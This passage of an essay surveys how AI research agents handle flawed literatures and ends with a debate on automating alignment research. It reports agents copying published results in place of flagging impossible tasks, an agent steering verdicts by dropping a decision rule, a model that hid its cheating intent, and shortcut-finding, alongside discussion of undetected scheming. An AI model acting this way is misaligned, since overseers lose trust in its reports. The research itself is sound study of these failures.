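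Companies also have investments to protect. A firm that has spent heavily on one drug target can assign its AI systems to work only on that target, so their research will reflect the firm's commitment even if the systems have none themselves. Telling them to be objective would not help, because the bias lies in the choice of question. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens.

Funding bodies could cause a similar problem even with no investment to defend. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* that if many research groups use the same models, their methods will become more alike. If funders then use AI to judge proposals, the AI may favour those that resemble past work. The essay offers no data on this, but the weak agreement between AI judges and experts in Evans's study is a reason to take the warning seriously. Jimenez and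 colleagues want institutions to reward judgement and originality as well as productivity.

Appeals to scientists to improve their methods have a poor record. In 1962 the psychologist Jacob Cohen published a much-cited call for studies with more statistical power. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of the subject in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011 and found no upward trend in power.

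Changing what journals accept looks more promising. *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, a follow-up to Smaldino and McElreath's model, cites evidence that registered reports contain far more negative findings than the rest of the literature. It concludes from simulations that such reforms, along with a modified lottery for research grants, can hinder the spread of bad methods. Journals could offer registered reports for AI-run studies too. But an AI system can run an experiment many times before anyone registers a plan, so journals would also need the logs to know that the registered run was the first.

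## What automated researchers do with a discredited literature

An AI system has no career to protect, but it can still accept a false idea because most of what it knows about a field comes from that field's publications. A system assigned to depression genetics in 2010 would have found mostly positive results about genes and stress, from studies that were nearly all too small to be informative. Automation weakens literature anchoring if systems discount results because the studies are weak, and strengthens it if they act on those results anyway.

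### How old errors reach a model

Language models learn from training text, and many research systems also search for papers when they start a task. A search can find a failed replication as soon as someone posts it, but the replication enters the training text only when developers build a new model.

Failed studies often go unpublished, and those that are published can be hard to find. *Dead Science Walking* (2026), Chauhan's position paper on AI research systems, cites a study of social science experiments in which researchers were 60 percentage points more likely to write up strong results than null ones. When researchers do publish a negative finding, they often leave it out of the title, abstract and keywords, which are the parts that standard literature searches cover. Search tools also favour documents that resemble the query, and a query about a hypothesis tends to resemble the abstracts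 of papers that support it.

Training data can also include retracted papers without any notice of their retraction. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers used to train language models, and found about 12,200. For 79% of a sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Many of these papers may contain no false claims, since journals also retract for plagiarism and duplicate publication, and only 27% of the retraction notices cited errors or unreliable results.

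### The null result gap

Chauhan proposes a measure of how far a literature misleads its readers, called the null result gap:

Δ = (share of published hypotheses presented as successful) − (share that survive testing)

Chauhan estimates the gap for psychology at 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. The 0.36 comes from the 2015 replication project. Chauhan presents the 0.92 as an assumption and gives no source for it. Using the SCORE programme's 49% replication rate for psychology would reduce the gap to 0.43, which is still large. Chauhan's rough estimates for drug discovery and cancer biology are 0.60 and 0.35.

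Chauhan argues that an AI research system could amplify this gap in three stages. Its searches would favour positive papers, its writing would turn mixed evidence into a tidy story, and its automated reviewer would reward confident, novel claims. Giving each stage a multiplier produces

1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18

Nobody has measured these multipliers. Chauhan based them loosely on related findings, such as the tendency of AI judges to prefer whichever answer they see first, and calls them first-order estimates. Lower values of 1.2, 1.15 and 1.1 would give a product of 1.52. A reviewer that caught errors would have a multiplier below 1, but Chauhan defines every multiplier as at least 1. Amplification is therefore built into the formula, which can't be used to test for it.

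The result is also hard to interpret. Multiplying psychology's gap by 2.18 gives 1.22, but a difference between two shares cannot exceed 1. Chauhan says the figure is an index, not a probability. Even so, a system that presented every hypothesis in this literature as a success would widen the gap only to 0.64 (1 − 0.36), or 1.14 times its original size. Psychology's literature is already so positive that a system could produce most of that gap just by repeating it.

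Chauhan suggests measuring the multipliers by building test collections with a known number of null results, then checking how many a system retrieves and how fairly it summarises them. Chauhan also suggests asking automated reviewers to score positive and negative reports that rest on equally good evidence.

### Do models recognise discredited papers?

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three models without web search on 161 retracted papers. The papers had attracted a lot of attention online and were chosen to give the models the best chance of having learned about the retractions. Given the title and abstract, the models classified between 82% and 88% of the papers as not retracted. Given the full texts of other papers, they wrongly reported a retraction in about one of every 900 answers. When they correctly identified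 a retraction, the reasons they gave were often wrong.

Asking the models to look for errors instead would not have helped, because a system that discarded every paper they criticised would discard most of the literature. All three reported "clear errors" in most of the ordinary published papers Thelwall gave them, and one did so for nearly every paper.

Chauhan describes two similar tests from 2025. In one, ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers that were retracted or under suspicion, and no report mentioned the problem. In the other, three chatbots used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell papers in their answers.

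The models in these tests are small or old, but a more capable model would have the same difficulty if it had no information about the retraction. Gracia showed five models 59 passages of European Union law that contained official errors, each beside its corrected version, and asked which one applied. The models chose the correction 53% of the time, about the same as chance. When each passage had a date and a label marking it as the original or the correction, the four larger models were right at least 99% of the time. The test was easy and used law rather than science, but it suggests that a retraction notice works well if the model sees it together with the paper.

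A failed replication usually comes with no such notice, so a system has to find the later study and judge whether it outweighs the first. Chauhan imagines a system that proposes new treatments based on ego depletion because its search returned only the early positive papers. This is plausible, but Chauhan did not test whether any system fails this way.

### What models cite and how they summarise

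Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed the citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language processing and had six models choose works to cite and write replacements. An AI judge classified 19% of the human citations as contrasting, meaning they disagreed with the cited work or claimed to improve on it. For the models, the share was 10.7% to 17.2%. Depending on the model, supportive sentences replaced 12.5% to 31.1% of the contrasting ones, while contrasting sentences replaced only 3.6% to 7.6% of the supportive ones.

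The models saw little more than the neighbouring sentences and the paper's title, so they had to guess what the author meant to say. But unbiased guesses would probably not have leaned so heavily towards agreement. Giving one of the models web search made almost no difference.

The models also chose more heavily cited papers than people did, typically with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations, although the difference was smaller for contrasting citations, and for two models it was reversed. In contrasting citations, the models chose papers 1.6 to 3.3 years older than those people chose. This puts failed replications at a disadvantage, because they are always newer than the studies they contradict and usually less cited.

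*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports a larger bias. The works that ten models cited had median citation counts between 359 and 1,132, compared with 50 to 100 for their fields. But human authors also favor famous papers, so comparing the models' citations with human choices is fairer.

The models did better than people in one respect. Human authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7% to 10% of cases, compared with at most 1.6% for the models. This could help in a field where believers mostly cite one another, as in surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs.

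Models concentrate on the same papers even when they have no signs of fame to go on. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, gave eleven models real abstracts from one machine learning topic, with invented authors and no citation counts. Each model repeatedly chose up to ten papers from random sets of 30. The most popular tenth of the papers received 23% to 30% of the citations, compared with 15.6% under random choice. Models from different companies favoured largely the same papers, and even with the best mixture of models, 55% of the excess over random choice remained.

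Eight human experts showed no detectable shared preference, although one of them did most of the work. The study suggests that a second opinion from another company's model is less independent than it looks, and that if one model ignores a paper, the others probably will too. It does not show that the favoured papers were worse than the others.

Models can also overstate the papers they do cite. Chauhan reports a 2025 study by Peters and Chin-Yee in which models overgeneralised scientific findings in 26% to 73% of summaries. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to broaden a claim. For example, a model might turn a result about one group of patients into a statement about patients in general.

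### Checking every reference

The case for automated researchers is that they can check far more than people have time for. Retractions are the easiest example. Gracia looked up 397 retracted papers in OpenAlex, a free index of research, and found 392 marked as retracted. Yet 53% of the 397 had received a citation a year or more after their retraction. A program that looked up every reference in OpenAlex before using it would have caught nearly all of these papers, regardless of what its underlying model remembered.

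Reading every failed replication is harder, because the system must first find them all. *TaxoBench* (2026) compared the papers that AI research agents retrieved with those that experts had cited on the same topics. The best of seven agents found 21% of the experts' papers, and none of three newer agents found more than about 25%. Two experts wouldn't cite exactly the same papers, but an agent that misses three-quarters of an expert's list could easily miss the one study that contradicts the rest. Libraries of replications, such as FORRT's, would help by giving agents a single place to look.

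### Rerunning published analyses

Agents have made the most progress in reproduction, which, unlike replication, repeats a study's analysis on its original data. The AI system received both the data and the original authors' code in two of the main tests from 2026, *Scaling Reproducibility* (Xu and Yang, 2026) and *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026). In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026), agents had to write their own code from a description of the methods. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) supplied the paper, the data and a claim to test.

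| Study | Papers | Original code supplied? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Yang | 251 | Yes | 94.4% fully reproduced |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | 54 | Yes | 78.0% fully reproduced by Claude Code, 35.8% by Codex |
| Kohler and colleagues | 48 | No | Estimates had the right sign 85–91% of the time (three best agents) |
| Holtdirk and colleagues | 169 | No | Same conclusion in 80%, nearly the same effect size in 24% |

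These rates reflect the agents' abilities more than the quality of the literature, because the studies mostly used papers with materials that were available and, in two cases, already known to work. Xu and Yang started with 384 political science papers, but 109 had no public data or code and another 24 relied on restricted data. When Kohler's agents failed, it was mainly because the paper had not fully described its methods.

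The work is fast and cheap. Xu and Yang's system took a median of less than ten minutes per paper it could run. Holtdirk's team made five attempts per study and capped each at $5, so no study cost more than $25. An earlier project needed 507 human analysts and several years to reanalyse 100 studies.

Automated researchers work fast enough to audit a method across a whole field. Xu and colleagues had spent about four years reanalysing 67 political science studies that used instrumental variables, a technique for estimating cause and effect. The automated system extended the analysis to 92 studies within days, although people had already designed the tests. In the larger set, the technique's estimates were again typically about three times as large as those from ordinary regression. Among non-experimental studies, the difference was greatest where the instrument was weakest, which suggests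 that many published estimates are biased.

### Will an agent contradict the paper?

An agent that checks a discredited literature is useful only if it reports results the original authors would not like. Alizadeh and colleagues included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. When Claude Code and Codex had not seen the published paper, they always correctly reported that the tasks were impossible. With the paper available, Claude Code did so 63% of the time and Codex 90%, because the agents tended to take the missing numbers from the paper. When the instructions also told them to favour analyses that matched the published results, the rates were 70% for Claude Code and 60% for Codex.

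Kohler's team had the same problem in early versions of its system, where agents often copied results they could see. The team solved it by hiding the results, and any journal using such agents could do the same.

It is less clear whether Holtdirk's agent was anchored to the original papers. In 82 studies that people had also reanalysed, it reached the original conclusion 95% of the time, compared with 83% for the human analysts. Its effect sizes correlated more closely with the original ones (0.46) than with those from the human reanalyses (0.11). But the human analysts could choose their own approach, while the agent was told to test one specific claim. When the agent was told to be sceptical instead of supportive, the rate at which it recovered the original effect size changed by only four percentage points, which is some evidence against simple deference.

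Even a perfectly independent reproduction would miss the main fault in several of the fields described earlier. An agent could reproduce a small candidate-gene study exactly, because the arithmetic was not the problem. It could do more good by calculating the study's statistical power or by flagging findings with p-values above 0.005, a rule that predicted replication about as well as betting markets did. Software could apply these checks to a whole literature using only the published papers. The checks would show which findings to doubt, but testing whether an effect is real would still take new data.

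Automated researchers could also help fill the gap in the record by reporting their own failures. A person has to spend time writing up an abandoned experiment, whereas software can save the plan, code and result automatically. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence* that current systems rarely keep their failed experiments. Their own design does, though they have not shown that this makes its research more reliable. Chauhan wants public databases that list each failed study's hypothesis, method and effect size in a form that software can read. Companies would have to be willing to contribute, and a drug company may prefer to keep its failures private so that its competitors repeat them.

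## Which sources of inertia automation would remove and which it would keep

Automating research would help most if it removed the causes that kept flawed paradigms going longest. The table compares the main cases except the star scientists' subfields, which had no known error to correct.

| Case | Years from decisive evidence to abandonment | Cost and clarity of the test | Replacement available? | Main source of inertia |
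|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical mastectomy | 10–15 from Crile's figures (1961), none from the 1981 report | Randomised trial lasting years; clear | Yes, smaller operations | Surgeons resisted testing it |
| Candidate genes for depression | 5–10 from the 2011 review, almost none from the 2018–19 tests | Tens of thousands of people; clear | Yes, for groups that could join a consortium | Weak tests and selective publication |
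| Amyloid hypothesis | Undecided | 18-month trials of over 1,000 patients; ambiguous | Partly (tau) | Slow tests, perhaps some gatekeeping |
| Ego depletion | More than 8, by citations | 23 laboratories; fairly clear | Not needed | Authors unaware, or with nothing to lose |
| Hand-designed image features | About 1 | Shared contest; clear | Yes, neural networks | Little |
| Cold fusion | Less than 1 | Months of laboratory work; fairly clear | Not needed | Little |
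| Ostwald's ammonia | Less than 1 | One chemist's repeat; clear | Not for nine years | Little |
| 3SUM hypothesis | Weeks | A proof; beyond dispute | None agreed | None after the proof |

In each of the fast cases, other competent people could repeat or check the decisive test fairly cheaply, and the result was hard to dispute. When tests were expensive, correction was delayed mainly because researchers ran them late. Surgeons had been performing radical mastectomies for more than seventy years when Fisher's first trial began, and research on 5-HTTLPR had gone on for about two decades before anyone tested the variant in enough people.

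Ego depletion does not fit this pattern, because citations to it barely fell in the eight years after a large and fairly clear test. But an author gives up nothing by citing a paper. Radical mastectomy might look just as durable if historians had measured surgeons' beliefs by the papers they cited instead of the operations they performed.

Having a replacement mattered less than Kuhn's account suggests. Researchers gave up the 3SUM hypothesis without one, and they continued candidate-gene studies for some time after one was available.

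Eight well-known cases cannot settle which cause matters most, especially when people can choose the starting date that suits their explanation.

### Careers, gatekeepers and missing rivals

Automation removes the career motive more completely than any other source of inertia, although training can teach an AI system to prefer striking results, and its owner may have a financial stake in the answer. Deference to famous researchers should also weaken where journals manage to hide their names. Anchoring on the published literature will probably weaken for errors that somebody has already flagged, but it will persist for unflagged errors unless programs also judge how strong each study was.

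Automation seems more likely to move gatekeeping than to remove it. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent worked through it 20 times. The agents' methods varied at least as much as the human teams' methods, and their estimates were mostly similar. Prompting the agents to adopt an anti-immigration outlook changed their methods but not their average estimates or verdicts. Among the human teams, researchers' prior views had been associated with their conclusions, so the agents were less partisan in this respect.

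Their verdicts were easier to steer. When the prompt told Claude Code to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, it declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%, although its estimates hardly changed. It did this mainly by leaving out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict. A laboratory could guard against this by fixing the rule in advance and having a separate program apply it. Otherwise, whoever writes the prompt can decide the conclusion, and a reader who checks only the estimates will not notice.

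Automated researchers should also make it easier to find an alternative to a failing idea, but so far their suggestions cover a narrow range. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) asked 12 leading models from four companies for research hypotheses. Ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to 2.9 distinct ideas by a measure that discounts near-duplicates, and ten from ten different models amounted to only 3.6.

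Better instructions can widen the range of approaches. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes running nine copies of Claude in parallel on one problem. The copies soon converged on a few approaches when they chose their own, but they stayed more varied and got better results sooner when the team gave each one a different starting direction.

### Judges that share the author's mistakes

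Automation could worsen homophily more easily than any other source of inertia. In Akerlof and Michaillat's model, the bias ε measures how far evaluators favour their own side. An AI judge that shares the author's mistakes will behave like a biased evaluator, even if it has no loyalty to either side.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against the 33% expected by chance. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would probably exceed 33% too. But more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them, so this overlap may grow as models improve.

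Kim and colleagues then used one model as a judge, marking other models' answers against its own. The judge accepted wrong answers when it had made the same mistake, and it rejected a better model's correct answers to questions it had got wrong. It therefore overrated weaker models and underrated stronger ones. In research, a judge like this would tend to hold back ideas that corrected its own errors, as a grant reviewer who sincerely believes in a flawed paradigm does.

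AI reviewers may favour AI-written papers for similar reasons. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers scored AI-written papers higher than matched papers by people. Human readers then judged the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps, preferring the human paper 57% of the time and the AI paper 33%. These pairs probably overstate the AI reviewers' typical error, because choosing the largest gaps selects their worst misjudgements.

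The obvious remedy is to ask several models, but this helps much less if their errors are correlated. Suppose n judges are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have a correlation of r. Averaging their answers is then only as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average r of 0.77. Three such models are worth 1.2 independent forecasters, and a thousand would be worth 1.3. For people, Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, three people are worth 2.1 independent forecasters, and a large crowd is worth nearly five.

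These figures probably exaggerate the contrast. The models are old, and the human correlations come from other research. Spiro also measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that estimates of how alike models are can change drastically depending on how the analyst defines independence and which models are chosen. Nobody has measured ε for AI judges of research, and the studies here suggest only that it could be substantial.

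How much a shared outlook matters also depends on the problem. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates researchers who each make a series of yes-or-no choices about method, where the value of one choice depends on some of the others. An AI that gave everyone the same advice helped only if the problem split into parts that researchers could solve separately and they relied on the AI moderately. Otherwise the community settled on one approach too early. Advice tailored to each researcher's other choices helped across a wider range of problems.

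### What faster research does in the model

Automation can change three quantities in Akerlof and Michaillat's model. More research labour raises λ, the rate at which established researchers produce new candidates for acceptance. Easier replication raises power, and evaluators that run on the same AI model may raise ε. Akerlof and Michaillat say the model could also describe grants and publications, so the candidates need not be people seeking tenure.

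Raising λ speeds up whatever is already happening and leaves the threshold σ* where it was. To start a recovery when the better paradigm has a share σ of the field, power must rise above

α + ε(1 − 2σ) / (1 + ε(1 − 2σ))

In the earlier example, the better paradigm has 20% of the field, α = 0.5, power = 0.55 and ε = 0.1. The formula gives 0.557, so the field falls just short, and the better paradigm takes about 750 years to shrink to 10%. Suppose automation makes λ a hundred times larger, raising it from 0.07 to 7 a year.

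| What else automation changes | Power | Bias ε | Threshold σ* | Better paradigm's share, starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.55 | 0.1 | 24% | Falls to 10% in 7.5 years |
| Better tests | 0.65 | 0.1 | No trap | Rises to 50% in 1.6 years |
| Better tests and more biased judges | 0.65 | 0.4 | 28% | Falls to 10% in 1.3 years |

If only the speed of research changes, the error becomes entrenched within a decade instead of over centuries. Better tests let the field abandon the error only if the judges' bias stays below about 0.29. At a bias of 0.4, the tests would need a power above 0.69. They fall short of that, and the better paradigm loses ground even faster than it would have with the old tests and the old judges.

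The numbers are invented, and the assumption that nobody changes their mind is even less accurate for AI than for surgeons. When a developer replaces an AI model, every copy can change at once. An automated field could therefore abandon a false paradigm, or adopt one, in a single update. If most research in a field ran on one company's model, correcting an error would depend heavily on whether that company noticed it.

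Zollman's model suggests that some automated researchers should keep working on unfashionable approaches, and running a few extra copies of a program costs far less than funding a rival university department.

### Where more labour cannot strengthen the test

Automation would help most where a shortage of labour was the problem. Software can rerun published analyses, tune neglected baselines and calculate the statistical power of every study in a literature. Several fields in the table needed this work but did little of it.

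In other cases, time or data limits progress. More analysts would not shorten the wait for participants in the donanemab prevention trial to fall ill, and they would not increase the small number of families with inherited Alzheimer's mutations.

Economists often have to wait for events that can test their theories. Akerlof and Michaillat describe Uriel Crocker, a Boston lawyer who argued in 1887 that an economy could have the capacity to produce more than people were willing and able to buy. A Harvard professor called the idea absurd. Economists dismissed it for almost half a century, until the Great Depression gave them strong evidence against the view that supply creates its own demand. Employing more economists in 1887 could not have produced that evidence sooner.

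More labour can sometimes lead to a better test, however. Copernicus's theory won few converts for decades, partly because astronomers could explain away any awkward observation by adjusting the old model. After 1609 Galileo's telescope showed moons around Jupiter and the phases of Venus, which were much harder to explain away. An automated researcher that found a reliable early marker of Alzheimer's could similarly shorten trials, but it would first take years to show that the marker predicts dementia.

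Some questions can't be settled by experiment, so running experiments faster wouldn't resolve them. Researchers can measure how often a model lies on a benchmark, but they need judgement to decide whether the benchmark captures the kind of honesty that matters. Adding a thousand researchers might only add more opinions, and if they were all copies of one model, they might share the same opinion.

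### The case for automating alignment research

AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, includes many questions of this kind. Researchers can test some of its tools in ordinary ways, as they did with sparse autoencoders. But nobody can safely give a very capable system the chance to seize power to find out whether it would.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes kinds of research by how people check them. Some research only has to improve a number, such as a model's error rate. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, people check ideas against experiments or mathematics, and they have a good record of reaching agreement. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the distant future, they can only think and argue, and their record is much worse.

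Carlsmith classes a lot of alignment research as normal science. In one of the essay's examples, researchers penalised a model for expressing bad intentions in its written reasoning, and found that it kept cheating but hid the intention. Other laboratories can repeat such experiments. Alignment researchers also have some advantages over biologists, because they can inspect and alter every part of a model and run experiments at the speed of a computer.

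The conceptual part includes working out which dangers to expect and whether the evidence as a whole shows that a system is safe. Carlsmith accepts that people judge such work poorly. He proposes automating the empirical part first, then using the automated labour to develop better ways of checking the conceptual part. For example, two AI systems could argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who does not know which is correct. Researchers who know the correct answer could measure how often the judge picks it, and try many versions of the debate to see which works best.

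Later results support the first half of this plan. Wen and colleagues' nine Claude copies were trying to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weaker one, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23, while the copies reached 0.97 in five days.

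*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported similar success in reducing ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. The methods also worked on benchmarks that the AI researchers had not seen. Experienced people had proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the best AI method beat the best human one on all seven. However, the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the AI figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

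These problems each had a score to improve, which makes them the easiest part of what Carlsmith hopes to automate. Even here the score could mislead, because the Claude copies found shortcuts, such as noticing that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was often correct. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They conclude that the main bottleneck is now designing good evaluations, which calls for human judgement.

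### The reply: errors that people will not catch

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that automated research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no AI tries to sabotage it. They are most worried about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

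They expect AI errors on such tasks to be harder to catch than human ones. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. AI systems also make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model being tested what the test is about. The volume of AI research may also push people to review it quickly.

Even correct papers can together support a wrong conclusion if they share an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each find no sign that a new model is scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. Suppose each paper's method would miss a scheming model 30% of the time. If their errors were independent, all ten would miss it about six times in a million (0.3^10). But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case every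 method fails. The chance that all ten miss the scheming model is then at least 10%, and another ten papers based on the same theory would not bring it below 10%.

In most sciences, later work would eventually expose a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues point out that in alignment, a developer might release a dangerous system based on a wrong assessment before anyone discovers the error.

Chen and colleagues answer that their study used a benchmark, rather than a fallible person's judgement, to determine whether a fix works. That defends their results well, but somebody still has to judge whether ten improved benchmarks make a system safe. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique*, an online essay, argues that only this last step is unusually hard to verify. Nobody can train a model directly on whether its research cures Alzheimer's either, because finding out takes too long, so AI companies have commercial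 reasons to solve much the same problem. This is reassuring about training automated researchers but less so about their mistakes, because a failed Alzheimer's drug does not prevent the next trial, whereas an unsafe AI system might prevent further attempts to make AI safe.

Carlsmith seems to have the better argument about individual findings, and Bowkis and colleagues about combining them into an overall verdict. Alignment research has fairly high power on questions with good benchmarks but low power on the overall verdict. If the same few AI models do the research and help judge it, the outcome could resemble the last row of the model's table, where better tests did not make up for more biased judges.

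### What each side would accept as evidence

Both sides propose similar experiments. Carlsmith suggests withholding recent results in string theory from an AI's training data, then seeing whether physicists from other specialities can recover them with its help. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether people who missed them at first can find them with an AI's help. Carlsmith allows that such experiments might show that even the best methods of this kind do not help very much. In that case, people would have to rely more on inspecting the models' internals and on studying whether good behaviour on tasks they can check carries over to harder ones.

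Bowkis and colleagues also want tests on problems that only experts can judge, and on finished research projects that a model has never seen. They would check whether AI systems make good predictions about related events, since that requires combining overlapping evidence. In another proposed test, one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team tries to find them with AI help. Consistent success on these tests should reduce their concern, at least for problems of similar difficulty.

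Researchers disagree about how far success would carry over to questions nobody can check. Carlsmith argues that evidence can support predictions about untried situations, just as people can be confident, before handing a friend a butcher's knife, that the friend will not stab them. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people cannot directly measure whether good performance carries over to a task if they cannot judge performance on it.

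Running the experiments at several levels of difficulty could narrow the gap. If non-experts with AI help did almost as well on specialist problems as on undergraduate ones, it would be more reasonable to expect similar results on problems slightly beyond the specialists' ability. A steady decline as difficulty rose would support Bowkis and colleagues. The hidden-error exercise would be especially useful because its organisers know which papers are wrong and could count how many of them the reviewers reject. That would give a direct estimate of alignment research's power to reject wrong papers.
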